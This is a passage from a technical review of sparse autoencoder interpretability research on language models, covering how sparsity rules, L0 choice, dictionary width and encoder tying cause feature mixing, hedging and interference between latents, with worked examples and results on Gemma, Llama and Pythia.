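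The sparsity rule shapes the region of activation space in which a latent fires. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of the other latents' activations. A latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Under TopK, a latent fires where fewer than $k$ others exceed it, and the region is a union of pyramids spreading out from one point. TopK can therefore isolate concepts that differ in angle, but it assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

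Hindupur and colleagues tested both assumptions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a separable cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of the cluster's points that are found). On a non-separable cluster, they never exceeded 0.5. TopK scored about the same on both clusters, but not especially well.

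A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% on nearly all the clusters. However, at high L0 but not at low L0, their latents also fired together across different concepts. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, this joint firing was widespread under all three rules.

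These results give a reason to let the number of active latents vary, although they are about mutually exclusive concepts and several features of a language model can be present on one token. Hindupur and colleagues did not analyse BatchTopK, but the account extends to it. Once a global threshold replaces the batch ranking, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, as under JumpReLU, and the number of active latents can adapt to the input.

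### Choosing the count by matching norms

None of the four rules says how many latents ought to fire. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to derive the number from the input. If unit-length feature directions were exactly perpendicular, Pythagoras would make the length of the feature vector $f$ equal to the length of the activation $x$. When the cosines between directions are at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value and the dictionary has $n$ entries, they prove that

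$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{1+\varepsilon(n-1)}\;\le\;\lVert f\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{1-\varepsilon(n-1)}$$

Their rule, top-AFA (for "approximate feature activation"), works through each input in four steps:

1. Subtract the offset from the input and measure the length of what remains.
2. Compute the activations with a ReLU and sort the latents by the length of their contributions.
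3. Add up the squared lengths from the largest down, and take the square root of each running total.
4. Stop where this root comes closest to the input's length.

For an input of length 4 and contributions of 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the square roots of the running sums of squares are 3, 3.61, 3.91, 4.03 and 4.06, and the rule keeps four latents. An extra loss term, $(\lVert z\rVert_2-\lVert x\rVert_2)^2$, trains the activation vector to have the same length as the input.

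The theorem gives this rule little support at realistic sizes. The experiments used GPT-2 with 768 dimensions and 12,288 latents, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.035 by the Welch bound. This makes $\varepsilon(n-1)$ at least 429, so the upper limit no longer applies and the lower limit can be as small as 1/430 of the squared input length. Length also doesn't determine how many latents fire, since one latent with activation 4 and sixteen latents with activation 1 give activation vectors of the same length.

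The rule activated many latents in practice. At layer 6, with the recommended weight of 1/32 on the extra loss, L0 was 2,037 and the normalised squared error was 0.000164. BatchTopK reached 0.000165 with 1,024 active latents. Both counts exceed the input's 768 dimensions, so the tiny error is not evidence that the SAE has found structure. The trainer also still has to choose the weight. Lowering it to 1/128 cut L0 to 315 but raised the error to 0.132, whereas TopK with 256 active latents had an error of 0.026. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they cannot explain why 1/32 works best.

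### How too small a count tilts the directions

Limiting how many latents may fire also changes which directions give the lowest loss, as a small example shows. A low L0 can therefore be harmful.

Suppose two perpendicular features $w_1$ and $w_2$ have length 1, and each has strength 1 when present. An SAE has two latents, uses TopK with $k=1$, has no offsets, and uses the same vectors in its encoder and decoder. Among inputs that contain at least one feature, a share $q$ contain both. If the SAE's vectors are $w_1$ and $w_2$, it reconstructs single-feature inputs exactly and misses one feature when both are present. The mean squared error over non-empty inputs is therefore $q$, or 0.20 if 20% of them contain both features.

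Now tilt each latent by an angle $t$ towards the other feature:

$$v_1=\cos t\,w_1+\sin t\,w_2,\qquad v_2=\sin t\,w_1+\cos t\,w_2$$

An active latent $v$ reconstructs $x$ as $(v\cdot x)\,v$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert x\rVert_2^2-(v\cdot x)^2$. If only one feature is present, this is $1-\cos^2 t=\sin^2 t$. If both are, it is $2-(\cos t+\sin t)^2=1-\sin 2t$, whichever latent fires. The mean over non-empty inputs is

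$$E(t)=(1-q)\sin^2 t+q\,(1-\sin 2t)$$

At $t=0$ the slope is $-2q$, so a small tilt helps whenever the two features ever occur together. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\tan 2t=\frac{2q}{1-q}$$

For $q=0.2$ the right-hand side is 0.5, so $t$ is 13.3°. The error rises from 0 to 0.053 on single-feature inputs and falls from 1 to 0.553 on the rest, so the mean error drops from 0.20 to about 0.153. The cosine between the latents is $\sin 2t$, or 0.45, although the features are perpendicular.

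*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves this for any number of perpendicular features, again with shared vectors, TopK and no offsets. If some inputs contain more than $k$ features, tilting an active latent slightly towards an excluded feature lowers the expected error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training will move an SAE away from it even if the SAE starts there.

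### Correlated features in toy models

Their first experiment had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another SAE started at the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0. When the correlation was −0.4, they acquired a negative component instead. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

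There was no mixing at zero correlation, which is puzzling because the theorem requires only that features occur together. Two independent features, each present on a third of all inputs, would give the $q=0.2$ used in the illustration above. The offsets probably explain the difference. BatchTopK drops activations below a cutoff shared across the batch. If features are independent, the dropped part of feature 0 has the same average whichever other latents fire, and the decoder's offset can supply that average. Tilting then helps only if feature 0 is missing more or less than usual when a particular latent fires, so the tilt takes the sign of the correlation. Chanin and colleagues observed an offset of this kind in an SAE with one latent and two independent features. The latent learned one feature correctly, and the offset learned the other at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency.

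This explanation also covers the negative mixing, which the theorem does not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that anti-correlation reverses the tilt, but in their proof the gain depends on the product of two positive strengths, which can't change sign.

A larger toy model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at three levels:

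| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes correlated features, those for frequent features most severely |
| 11 | The SAE recovers the true features |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

The damage at 18 has a different cause. If more latents may fire than there are features present, several tilted latents can cancel one another's errors, as two columns on either side of a single direction do. Wrong directions can then give a loss as low as the correct ones give, but no lower.

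At an L0 of 5, the loss favours mixed latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had 4.88. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, but below the true L0, the correct dictionary would look worse than the mixed one on such a plot.

The L0 at the start of training also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, then gradually moved both to 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 kept many incorrect ones.

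### Looking for a suitable L0 in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of the $n$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(v_i,v_j)\rvert$$

If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions overlap and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve, and their L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

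They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, at a range of L0 values. As L0 fell below about 200, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply. The same region gave the best scores on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier detects a labelled concept from a few latents. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a long range above the bend, so it showed which L0 values were too low but not which was best.

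They estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma is around 200 to 250. Most public SAEs for which they found a recorded L0 had a value below 100. They conclude that most SAEs in use fire too few latents. This is plausible, but they base it on a few layers of two small models. The probing scores also support the conclusion, but those scores measure how well latents detect concepts, and a latent could improve at that simply by missing fewer cases.

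$c_{\text{dec}}$ also does not detect duplicates. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a thousand pairs of identical directions would raise the average by roughly 0.000002. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. The measure responds to faint mixing across the whole dictionary, but it does not separate that mixing from overlap already present in the network. It is therefore more useful for comparing L0 values on the same activations than for judging one SAE alone.

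Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training. Their procedure starts with L0 too high, estimates how $c_{\text{dec}}$ changes with L0, and slowly lowers L0. It worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models.

### Too few latents: feature hedging

An SAE can also mix features because it has too few latents in total, however many may fire. Chanin and colleagues isolated this fault, feature hedging, in an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features. (Shi and colleagues list the work as a preprint without peer review.) They varied how the second feature depended on the first:

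| How often feature 2 is present with feature 1, and without it | What the single latent learns | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | Feature 1 plus a positive part of feature 2 | No |
| 20% and 10% | The same at $\lambda=0.001$; feature 1 alone at $\lambda=0.1$ | Yes |
| 10% and 20% | Feature 1 minus a part of feature 2 | No |

The sparsity penalty discourages mixing only when mixing makes a latent fire more often. A latent with a positive part of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. There are no extra firings to penalise if feature 2 never occurs alone, or if the latent contains a negative part of it. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it learned both correlated features correctly even at $\lambda=0.001$, so the mixing came from having too few latents.

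The formula for $E(t)$ also applies when feature 2 occurs only alongside feature 1. If feature 2 is present in a share $q$ of the inputs that contain feature 1, a single latent tilted by an angle $t$ from feature 1 towards feature 2 has an error of exactly $(1-q)\sin^2 t+q(1-\sin 2t)$. In the table's top row, $q$ is 0.2 and the error is again smallest at $t = 13.3°$, where the latent's component along feature 2 is about 0.24 times its component along feature 1. Chanin and colleagues measured a ratio of about a quarter.

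To look for hedging in real SAEs, they continued training two copies of a trained SAE, one with 64 added latents and one without. If the old latents had been carrying parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old decoder directions should lose those parts. "Hedging degree" measures how much the old directions differ between the two SAEs within the space spanned by the new directions, minus the same quantity for random directions. On Gemma-2-2b, hedging degree was above zero at every width tested from 128 to 65,536, and it was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than L1 SAEs. In one case, a single added latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component in that direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

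Widening the SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Chanin and colleagues therefore modified Matryoshka training, which requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input without the rest. Those small groups are narrow SAEs, so they hedge badly. Since hedging adds parts of specific features to a general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts them, a suitable weight on each group's loss can make the two cancel. In a toy model where three specific features were equally common, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave a nearly perfect SAE. When their frequencies were 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight balanced all three. On Gemma-2-2b, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger group improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, though higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts.

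### Telling the two faults apart

Feature mixing looks similar in the decoder whether it is caused by a low L0 or a narrow dictionary. In both cases, latents contain positive components of correlated features and negative components of anti-correlated ones.

| | L0 too low | Too few latents |
|---|---|---|
| What is short | Places on each input | Entries in the dictionary |
| The mixed-in feature | Can have its own latent | Has no latent of its own |
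| Sign to look for | $c_{\text{dec}}$ falls as L0 rises at a fixed width | Old directions shed components when new latents join |
| Change that helps | A higher L0 | A wider SAE |

Chanin and colleagues found that varying L0 between about 5 and 200 had only a minor effect on hedging degree. This doesn't contradict *Sparse but Wrong*, because their test adds latents to the dictionary without raising the limit on how many may fire, so it can miss mixing caused by that limit.

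The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the toy model with 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were present on average. Some hedging remained even at that L0. Doubling the width while keeping the old $k$ may therefore reduce hedging but introduce mixing, because L0 is now too low.

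### Whether real activations have a correct L0

A correct L0 may exist only in toy models. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features, has a true L0 of 34 because its design fixes how often each feature is present. A language model has no such specification. Its features may become gradually weaker with no clear cutoff, in which case the count depends on how weak a feature can be and still be included.

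Some of the evidence supports the objection. At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly inputs project onto the decoder directions, expecting mixed latents to spread the projections more widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. At 750 it was even narrower, but there was also a separate hump of large projections. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it outperformed BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0. JumpReLU's $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 250 to 300, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK, so the best L0 depends on the sparsity rule even within one layer.

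For TopK, the average number of features present is the wrong target for $k$. In the illustration with two independent features, each present on a third of all inputs, the average is 0.67, which is below $k=1$, but the latents still tilt because one input in nine contains both features. To remove the pressure to tilt completely, $k$ would have to match the input with the most features, which would make it too high for most inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train TopK SAEs and expect their BatchTopK results to carry over, but this calculation suggests that TopK may do worse at the same average.

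So the objection refutes the idea that a model has one exact correct L0. It is much weaker against the finding that an L0 can be too low, which requires only that many inputs contain more features than the rule allows. The sharp rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ and the weaker probing below an L0 of about 200 support this finding in both language models.

Many SAEs outside language have no labelled probing tasks, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ may be the only guide to choosing $k$. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on a physics model and chose $k=16$ from 8, 16 and 32 by weighing reconstruction against sparsity. If all three values are too low, that comparison can favour mixed latents. Computing $c_{\text{dec}}$ for the three SAEs would require no further training. If it were still falling at $k=32$, that would be a reason to try a larger $k$.

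## Tied or free encoders, and which latents fire together

A sparsity rule sets how many latents fire on an input, but not which ones fire together. Two latents with overlapping decoder directions add to or cancel each other only on inputs where both are active, so the combined effect depends on when they fire together as well as on the angle between their directions. The encoder's design limits how an SAE can handle overlap between latents that fire together.

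### How often two latents would fire together by chance

Suppose that a TopK SAE has $p$ latents and picks $k$ of them at random on each input. A given latent is among them with probability $k/p$, and a second latent then takes one of the other places with probability $(k-1)/(p-1)$. The pair co-activates with probability

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{p(p-1)}$$

For $k=40$ and $p=16{,}384$, this is 1,560 divided by about 268 million, or 5.8 in a million inputs.

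An input with 40 active latents always contains 780 active pairs, so the average over all pairs equals this baseline whatever the latents represent. Costa and Tolooshams varied $k$ and the width of TopK SAEs and found that mean co-activation closely followed the formula (leaving dead latents out of $p$), as the counting requires. Under BatchTopK, the number of active latents varies between inputs, and its variance adds to the numerator. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, the numerator rises from 1,560 to 1,960, even if no two latents are specifically related.

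So the evidence comes from individual pairs, and the formula is seriously weak for these because it assumes that all latents fire equally often. If latents $i$ and $j$ fire $n_i$ and $n_j$ times in $N$ tokens, independence predicts $n_in_j/N$ joint firings. Three invented pairs in a sample of a million tokens show the difference.

| Pair | Separate firings | Joint firings | Ratio to 5.8 | Ratio to $n_in_j/N$ | Jaccard | Phi |
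|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and unrelated | 50,000 and 50,000 | 2,500 | 430 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Rare and related | 1,000 and 1,000 | 500 | 86 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One nested in the other | 50,000 and 500 | 500 | 86 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The equal-rates baseline makes the unrelated pair look like the most strongly related of the three. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines the measures in the last two columns, along with several others. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two latents' on-or-off firing, and it is zero when they fire independently.

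Jaccard similarity ranks the nested pair below the unrelated one, so it is a poor way to find a narrow latent that fires only when a broad one does. The overlap coefficient, which divides by the smaller of the two firing counts, is 1 for the nested pair. The simple matching coefficient also counts tokens where neither latent fires, so it is above 0.99 for almost any two rare latents and is of little use for comparing them.

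Some pairs of latents will also fire together far more often than expected by chance alone. An SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs. If each pair were expected to fire together 5.8 times and the counts followed a Poisson distribution, about 400 pairs would fire together 20 or more times. Real counts vary even more because tokens from the same document share a topic.

One can also summarise joint firing across a whole SAE in a single number. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does this with the effective rank, a measure from earlier work. To compute it, collect the activations in a matrix $Z$ with one row per input, and take the eigenvalues $\tilde\lambda_i$ of $Z^\top Z$, scaled to sum to 1. The effective rank is

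$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i\ln\tilde\lambda_i\Big)$$

Two equally strong latents have an effective rank of 2 if they never fire together, and 1 if they always fire together at equal strength. But the effective rank also falls when one latent is stronger than the other, so a low value doesn't prove that latents fire together. For example, if two latents never fire together and one has nine times the total squared activation of the other, the effective rank is 1.38.

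### Clusters, lobes and modules

In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared how often latents fire together in real SAEs with the $n_in_j/N$ baseline. They counted joint firings on single tokens in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 49,152, and in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. The counts were more spread out than they would be if latents fired independently. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, and a smaller number fired together more often than expected.

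They then linked latents with high Jaccard similarity and removed the weak links until no connected group had more than 200 members. Most latents ended up alone. As the SAEs got wider, joint firing became rarer and the groups became smaller. This is partly because, once L0 levels off, as it did near 30 in GPT-2 Small, doubling the width cuts the average rate of joint firing to a quarter. The cap of 200 is also a quarter of the narrowest dictionary but 0.4% of the widest. Fewer pairs exceeded their own expected counts in the wide SAEs, which is better evidence that wide SAEs have more independent latents.

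In some groups, the latents make sense only when considered together. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, one cluster fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It contains a latent for "some of" and another for "all of". Both fire on "most of", and their relative strengths track the quantity, with the "some of" latent stronger on "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger on "almost all of". A cluster in GPT-2 Small fires on "how", and its latents for questions and for degree ("how difficult this is") are both active when "how" could mean either.

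Looking at latents one at a time can mislead in such cases. Layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that also seems to be about Tuesday. Clarke and colleagues found that the eighth fires alongside each of the other seven when the token has no space before it. Those seven fire on different days, so the eighth connects them. The corresponding cluster for months is missing May, although the SAE has a latent for it.

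Such omissions are a problem for the method because latents can belong together without firing together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares such latents to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire in one region of an animal's surroundings. A group of latents could similarly cover a curved surface in activation space, with each latent firing on one patch. Latents for neighbouring patches would fire together, but those for distant patches would not.

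Li and colleagues tested whether latents that fire in the same stretch of text also have similar decoder directions. For a Gemma-2-2b SAE with about 16,000 latents, they recorded which latents fired in the same block of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. They then clustered the latents by phi coefficient, without using the decoder. One of the clusters, which they called "lobes", was most active on code and mathematics. When they divided the latents into three lobes, one of the other two was most active on short messages and dialogue, and the other on scientific papers. A clustering based only on decoder cosines agreed with these lobes more than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted a latent's lobe from its decoder direction beat one given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

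Those numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of latents even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from zero. Two latents can also share a block without ever firing on the same token, so the lobes reflect shared subject matter and provide little evidence about interference.

Other studies have looked for groups that span layers. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents per layer. They built modules from short prompts such as a question about China's capital:

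1. Keep every latent that is among the five strongest in its layer on at least one token.
2. Link two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, since these tend to be generic.
4. Treat each connected group that remains as a module.

Two latents can easily have a high correlation on a short prompt. If both fire only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1. Interventions give stronger evidence. When Deng and colleagues silenced the China module and amplified the Nigeria module, Gemma answered questions about China with facts about Nigeria. Swaps of this kind succeeded in 96% of cases for countries, 75% for words to translate and 48% for verbs. Changing the verb and the requested operation together worked in only 19%. These modules connect different layers,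 so they may follow one feature through the network, and they don't show that latents within a single SAE are redundant.

The set of active latents may not be the proper unit of analysis. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared the overlap between active sets with human judgements of how similar concepts are. The overlap aligned with human judgements, but less well than the cosine similarity between the activations did.

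### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams combine the angle between two latents with the way they fire. Suppose that latents 1 and 2 have unit directions $v_1=(1,\,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, with a cosine of 0.6, and that they fire at 4 and 3 on the same input. The squared length of their joint contribution is

$$\lVert 4v_1+3v_2\rVert_2^2 = 4^2+3^2+2\times0.6\times4\times3 = 39.4$$

Separately, the latents would account for 25. The other 14.4 comes from their interaction. Effective interference is half of this cross term, averaged over all inputs, and it has three factors:

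$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both latents fire, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. If the pair above fires together on 1% of inputs, always with activations of 4 and 3, its effective interference is $0.6\times0.01\times12=0.072$.

| Pair | Cosine | Both fire on | Average product | Effective interference |
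|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked pair | 0.6 | 1% | 12 | 0.072 |
| Rarer but stronger | 0.6 | 0.1% | 120 | 0.072 |
| Pointing apart | −0.6 | 1% | 12 | −0.072 |
| Nearly parallel, never together | 0.95 | 0% | none | 0 |

Multiplying a decoder column by a positive factor and dividing its activations by the same factor leaves $I_{ij}$ unchanged if $\rho_{ij}$ is the unnormalised dot product of the columns. Cosine similarity alone ranks pairs by interference only if every pair has the same average product of activations over all inputs.

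Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative ones destructive, but they warn that the names describe only how the contributions add up. Redundancy itself produces constructive interference. For example, suppose one latent makes a contribution of length 5, with a squared length of 25. If two identical latents that fire at 2.5 each replace it, the reconstruction stays the same. Their individual squared lengths are 6.25 each, and the remaining 12.5, half the total, is now interference.

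### Four ways to accommodate overlap

A tied encoder reuses the decoder directions as its own vectors, while a free, or untied, encoder learns a separate vector for each latent. The choice matters in the worked pair, where the joint contribution is $x=4v_1+3v_2=(5.8,\,2.4)$, because a tied encoder without offsets overestimates both latents. The dot product of $x$ with $v_1$ is 5.8 instead of 4, because latent 2 adds 1.8, and the dot product with $v_2$ is 5.4 instead of 3.

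For an active latent with encoder vector $w_i$ and offset $b_i$, Costa and Tolooshams write the input as the reconstruction plus an error $r$. This gives

$$0=(w_i^\top v_i-1)\,z_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i^\top v_j)\,z_j+b_i+w_i^\top r$$

The first term is the encoder's error in measuring the latent's own contribution, and the sum is the leak from the other latents. For a fixed set of active latents, the best activations leave a reconstruction error at right angles to all of their decoder directions, so the last term is zero in a tied encoder. If the decoder columns also have unit length, the first term is zero too. If there is also no offset, the leaks must add up to zero.

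For two active latents, this is possible only if their directions are perpendicular, and training does push them that way. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ on a single input changes the cosine from $\rho$ to about

$$\rho-2\eta\,\rho\,\lVert z_iv_i-z_jv_j\rVert_2^2$$

On the worked input, a step of 0.001 lowers the cosine from 0.60 to 0.57. The push apart depends on how much the two contributions differ, so it is weak for near-duplicates. For latents that fire equally strongly, it is about 24 times weaker at a cosine of 0.99 than at 0.6. A tied encoder is therefore bad at separating the most redundant pairs.

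Perpendicular latents may also misdescribe the network. If the network stores two features along $v_1$ and $v_2$, latents along $(1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$ can reconstruct any mixture of the features exactly. However, the second feature at strength 3 is $(1.8,\,2.4)$, which activates both latents even when the feature occurs alone.

The other three remedies keep the overlap and correct the activations. The table shows the results of fitting each remedy to the worked input and then applying it to an input that contains only feature 1, at strength 4.

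| Encoder for latent 1 | Both features present | Feature 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tied, no correction | 5.8 | 4 |
| Tied, with an offset of −1.8 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Tied, with a gain of 0.69 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Separate vector $(1,\,-0.75)$ | 4 | 4 |

An offset, usually called a bias, subtracts a constant, so it can cancel the leak on average but not on each input. If latent 2 fires at 2 on half the inputs and at 4 on the rest, an offset of −1.8 leaves latent 1 at 3.4 or 4.6 instead of 4. A gain multiplies the whole encoder vector by a number, here $4/5.8$, so it scales down the latent's own signal along with the leak.

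A separate encoder vector can remove the leak itself. The vector $(1,\,-0.75)$ has a dot product of 1 with $v_1$ and 0 with $v_2$, so latent 1 gets the right activation at any strength of either feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) likewise describes decoder vectors as contributing to the reconstruction and encoder vectors as extracting each latent's strength with as little interference as possible.

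Even a free encoder cannot remove every leak. If a dictionary of 16,384 directions spans a 768-dimensional space, no nonzero encoder vector can be at right angles to all but one of them. Each latent uses the same encoder vector whichever other latents fire with it, so it can at best suppress the leaks that are frequent or large.

### Experiments on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 200 million tokens and an L0 of about 40 (45 for JumpReLU). The decoder columns had unit length in every run, and each encoder began as a copy of the decoder. The percentages below come from a separate set of 2 million tokens.

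| Variance left unexplained | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 11.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Tied, with offset | 8.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Tied, with gain | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Tied, with offset and gain | 8.5 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Untied, no offset | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| *Dead latents in the untied run* | *0.5* | *5.4* | *6.1* | *17.6* |

Adding an offset to the tied encoder brings most of the improvement. An untied encoder lowers the unexplained variance by at most another 0.3 percentage points, but it nearly doubles the number of parameters and leaves more latents dead. A tied encoder with an offset is therefore a serious alternative for reconstruction. However, the experiment doesn't include the usual SAE design, which has both an untied encoder and an offset. The runs also had no extra loss to revive dead latents, and each entry in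 the table comes from one random seed.

In training curves averaged over three seeds, the total squared overlap in the constrained SAEs rose while their total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. This is consistent with a pressure that acts only on latents that fire together, and it qualifies the claim in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that standard SAEs encourage directions to be perpendicular across the whole dictionary.

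The learned offsets and gains were close to the values that would cancel the average leak. For offsets, the mean discrepancy was 0.04 to 0.05 in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and 0.11 to 0.14 in Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. In the untied SAEs, pairs of latents that fired together often or strongly tended to have decoder directions with positive cosines. The dot products between one latent's encoder vector and the other's decoder direction stayed near zero, so the encoder blocked the leak despite this overlap.

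Costa and Tolooshams measured the total effect by adding up the positive and negative interactions separately and dividing each total by the reconstruction's energy, which is its average squared length. In untied SAEs, the absolute values of the two totals added up to roughly 40–50% of the energy, and the net figure was about 15–25%. At the midpoints of both ranges, constructive interactions would be about 32% of the energy and destructive ones about 13%.

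The larger figure, a total of 40–50%, does not prove that latents overlap more than random directions do. Random unit directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029. If 40 latents with random directions fired equally strongly, their 780 pairs would give a total of about 112% of the energy, though unequal activations would reduce that. The net figure is stronger evidence, because positive and negative interactions between random directions would roughly cancel. Even so, with 40 equal activations, an average cosine of only 0.006 would produce a net share of 20%.

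The pattern doesn't seem specific to this training recipe. Untied SAEs that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2b generally had more interference than those trained with this recipe. In SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, interference was again lowest with a tied encoder and grew as the encoder became less constrained.

The theory behind these results covers a much narrower case than the experiments. It assumes that the set of active latents is fixed, and its result about perpendicular directions applies to two active latents, one input and a small step of plain gradient descent. The SAEs in the experiments had 40 active latents and were trained with large batches and the Adam optimiser. With more than two active latents, the leaks can cancel without any pair being perpendicular, and the tied SAEs did contain sizeable positive and negative interactions that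 largely cancelled. Interference can also fall because overlapping latents stop firing together, which the theory leaves out. Costa and Tolooshams accept that their experiments don't identify a single mechanism.

### What a high cosine means

A search for near-parallel decoder directions should also count how often each pair of latents fires together, because pairs with the same cosine similarity may do so often or rarely.

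If two latents with a cosine of 0.9 often fire together, their separate activations are hard to interpret. In the worked pair, removing only latent 1 lowers the squared length of the contribution from 39.4 to 9, a drop of 30.4, and removing only latent 2 lowers it by 23.4. The two drops add up to 53.8, more than the original 39.4, because each includes the interaction between the latents. It is better to study what such a pair does by ablating both latents at once.

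If the latents never fire together, they don't interfere with each other on any input. They may still have the same function. For example, Zhang and Wang's "the" and "its" latents rarely fired together but had nearly the same effect on the model's output. Such pairs may be cases of feature sharding. Clarke and colleagues found something similar in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b. The latent for the word "one" matched a direction that separates number words from other text more closely than any other latent in that layer did, but it hardly ever fired with the latents for other number words.

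Free encoders make such pairs much easier to form. Suppose two latents in a tied SAE with unit-length columns and no offsets have directions with a cosine of 0.95. An input that lies exactly along the first direction and gives the first latent a pre-activation of 10 will give the second 9.5, so both will usually fire. A free encoder can give the two latents quite different encoder vectors, so that they respond to different inputs and still write almost the same direction.

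It takes a lot of text to show that two latents fire together less often than they would if they were independent. If two independent latents are expected to fire together 3 times in a sample, there is still a 5% chance that they never do. Two latents that each fire at the average rate for $k=40$ and $p=16{,}384$ reach that expected count after about 500,000 tokens. If each fires once in 10,000 tokens, reaching it takes 300 million tokens.

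## Finding latents that share a direction, and why they arise

Redundant latents have the same or nearly the same decoder direction, so the decoder weights alone are enough to find candidates. Explaining why two latents share a direction is harder, because one may be a useless duplicate produced by training, or the network itself may represent two different features in similar directions.

### Searching the decoder

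The search has four steps:

1. Remove the dead latents and divide each remaining decoder column by its length.
2. Compute the cosine between every two columns. With 65,536 latents the full table has 4.3 billion entries, so one works through it in blocks and stores only the large values.
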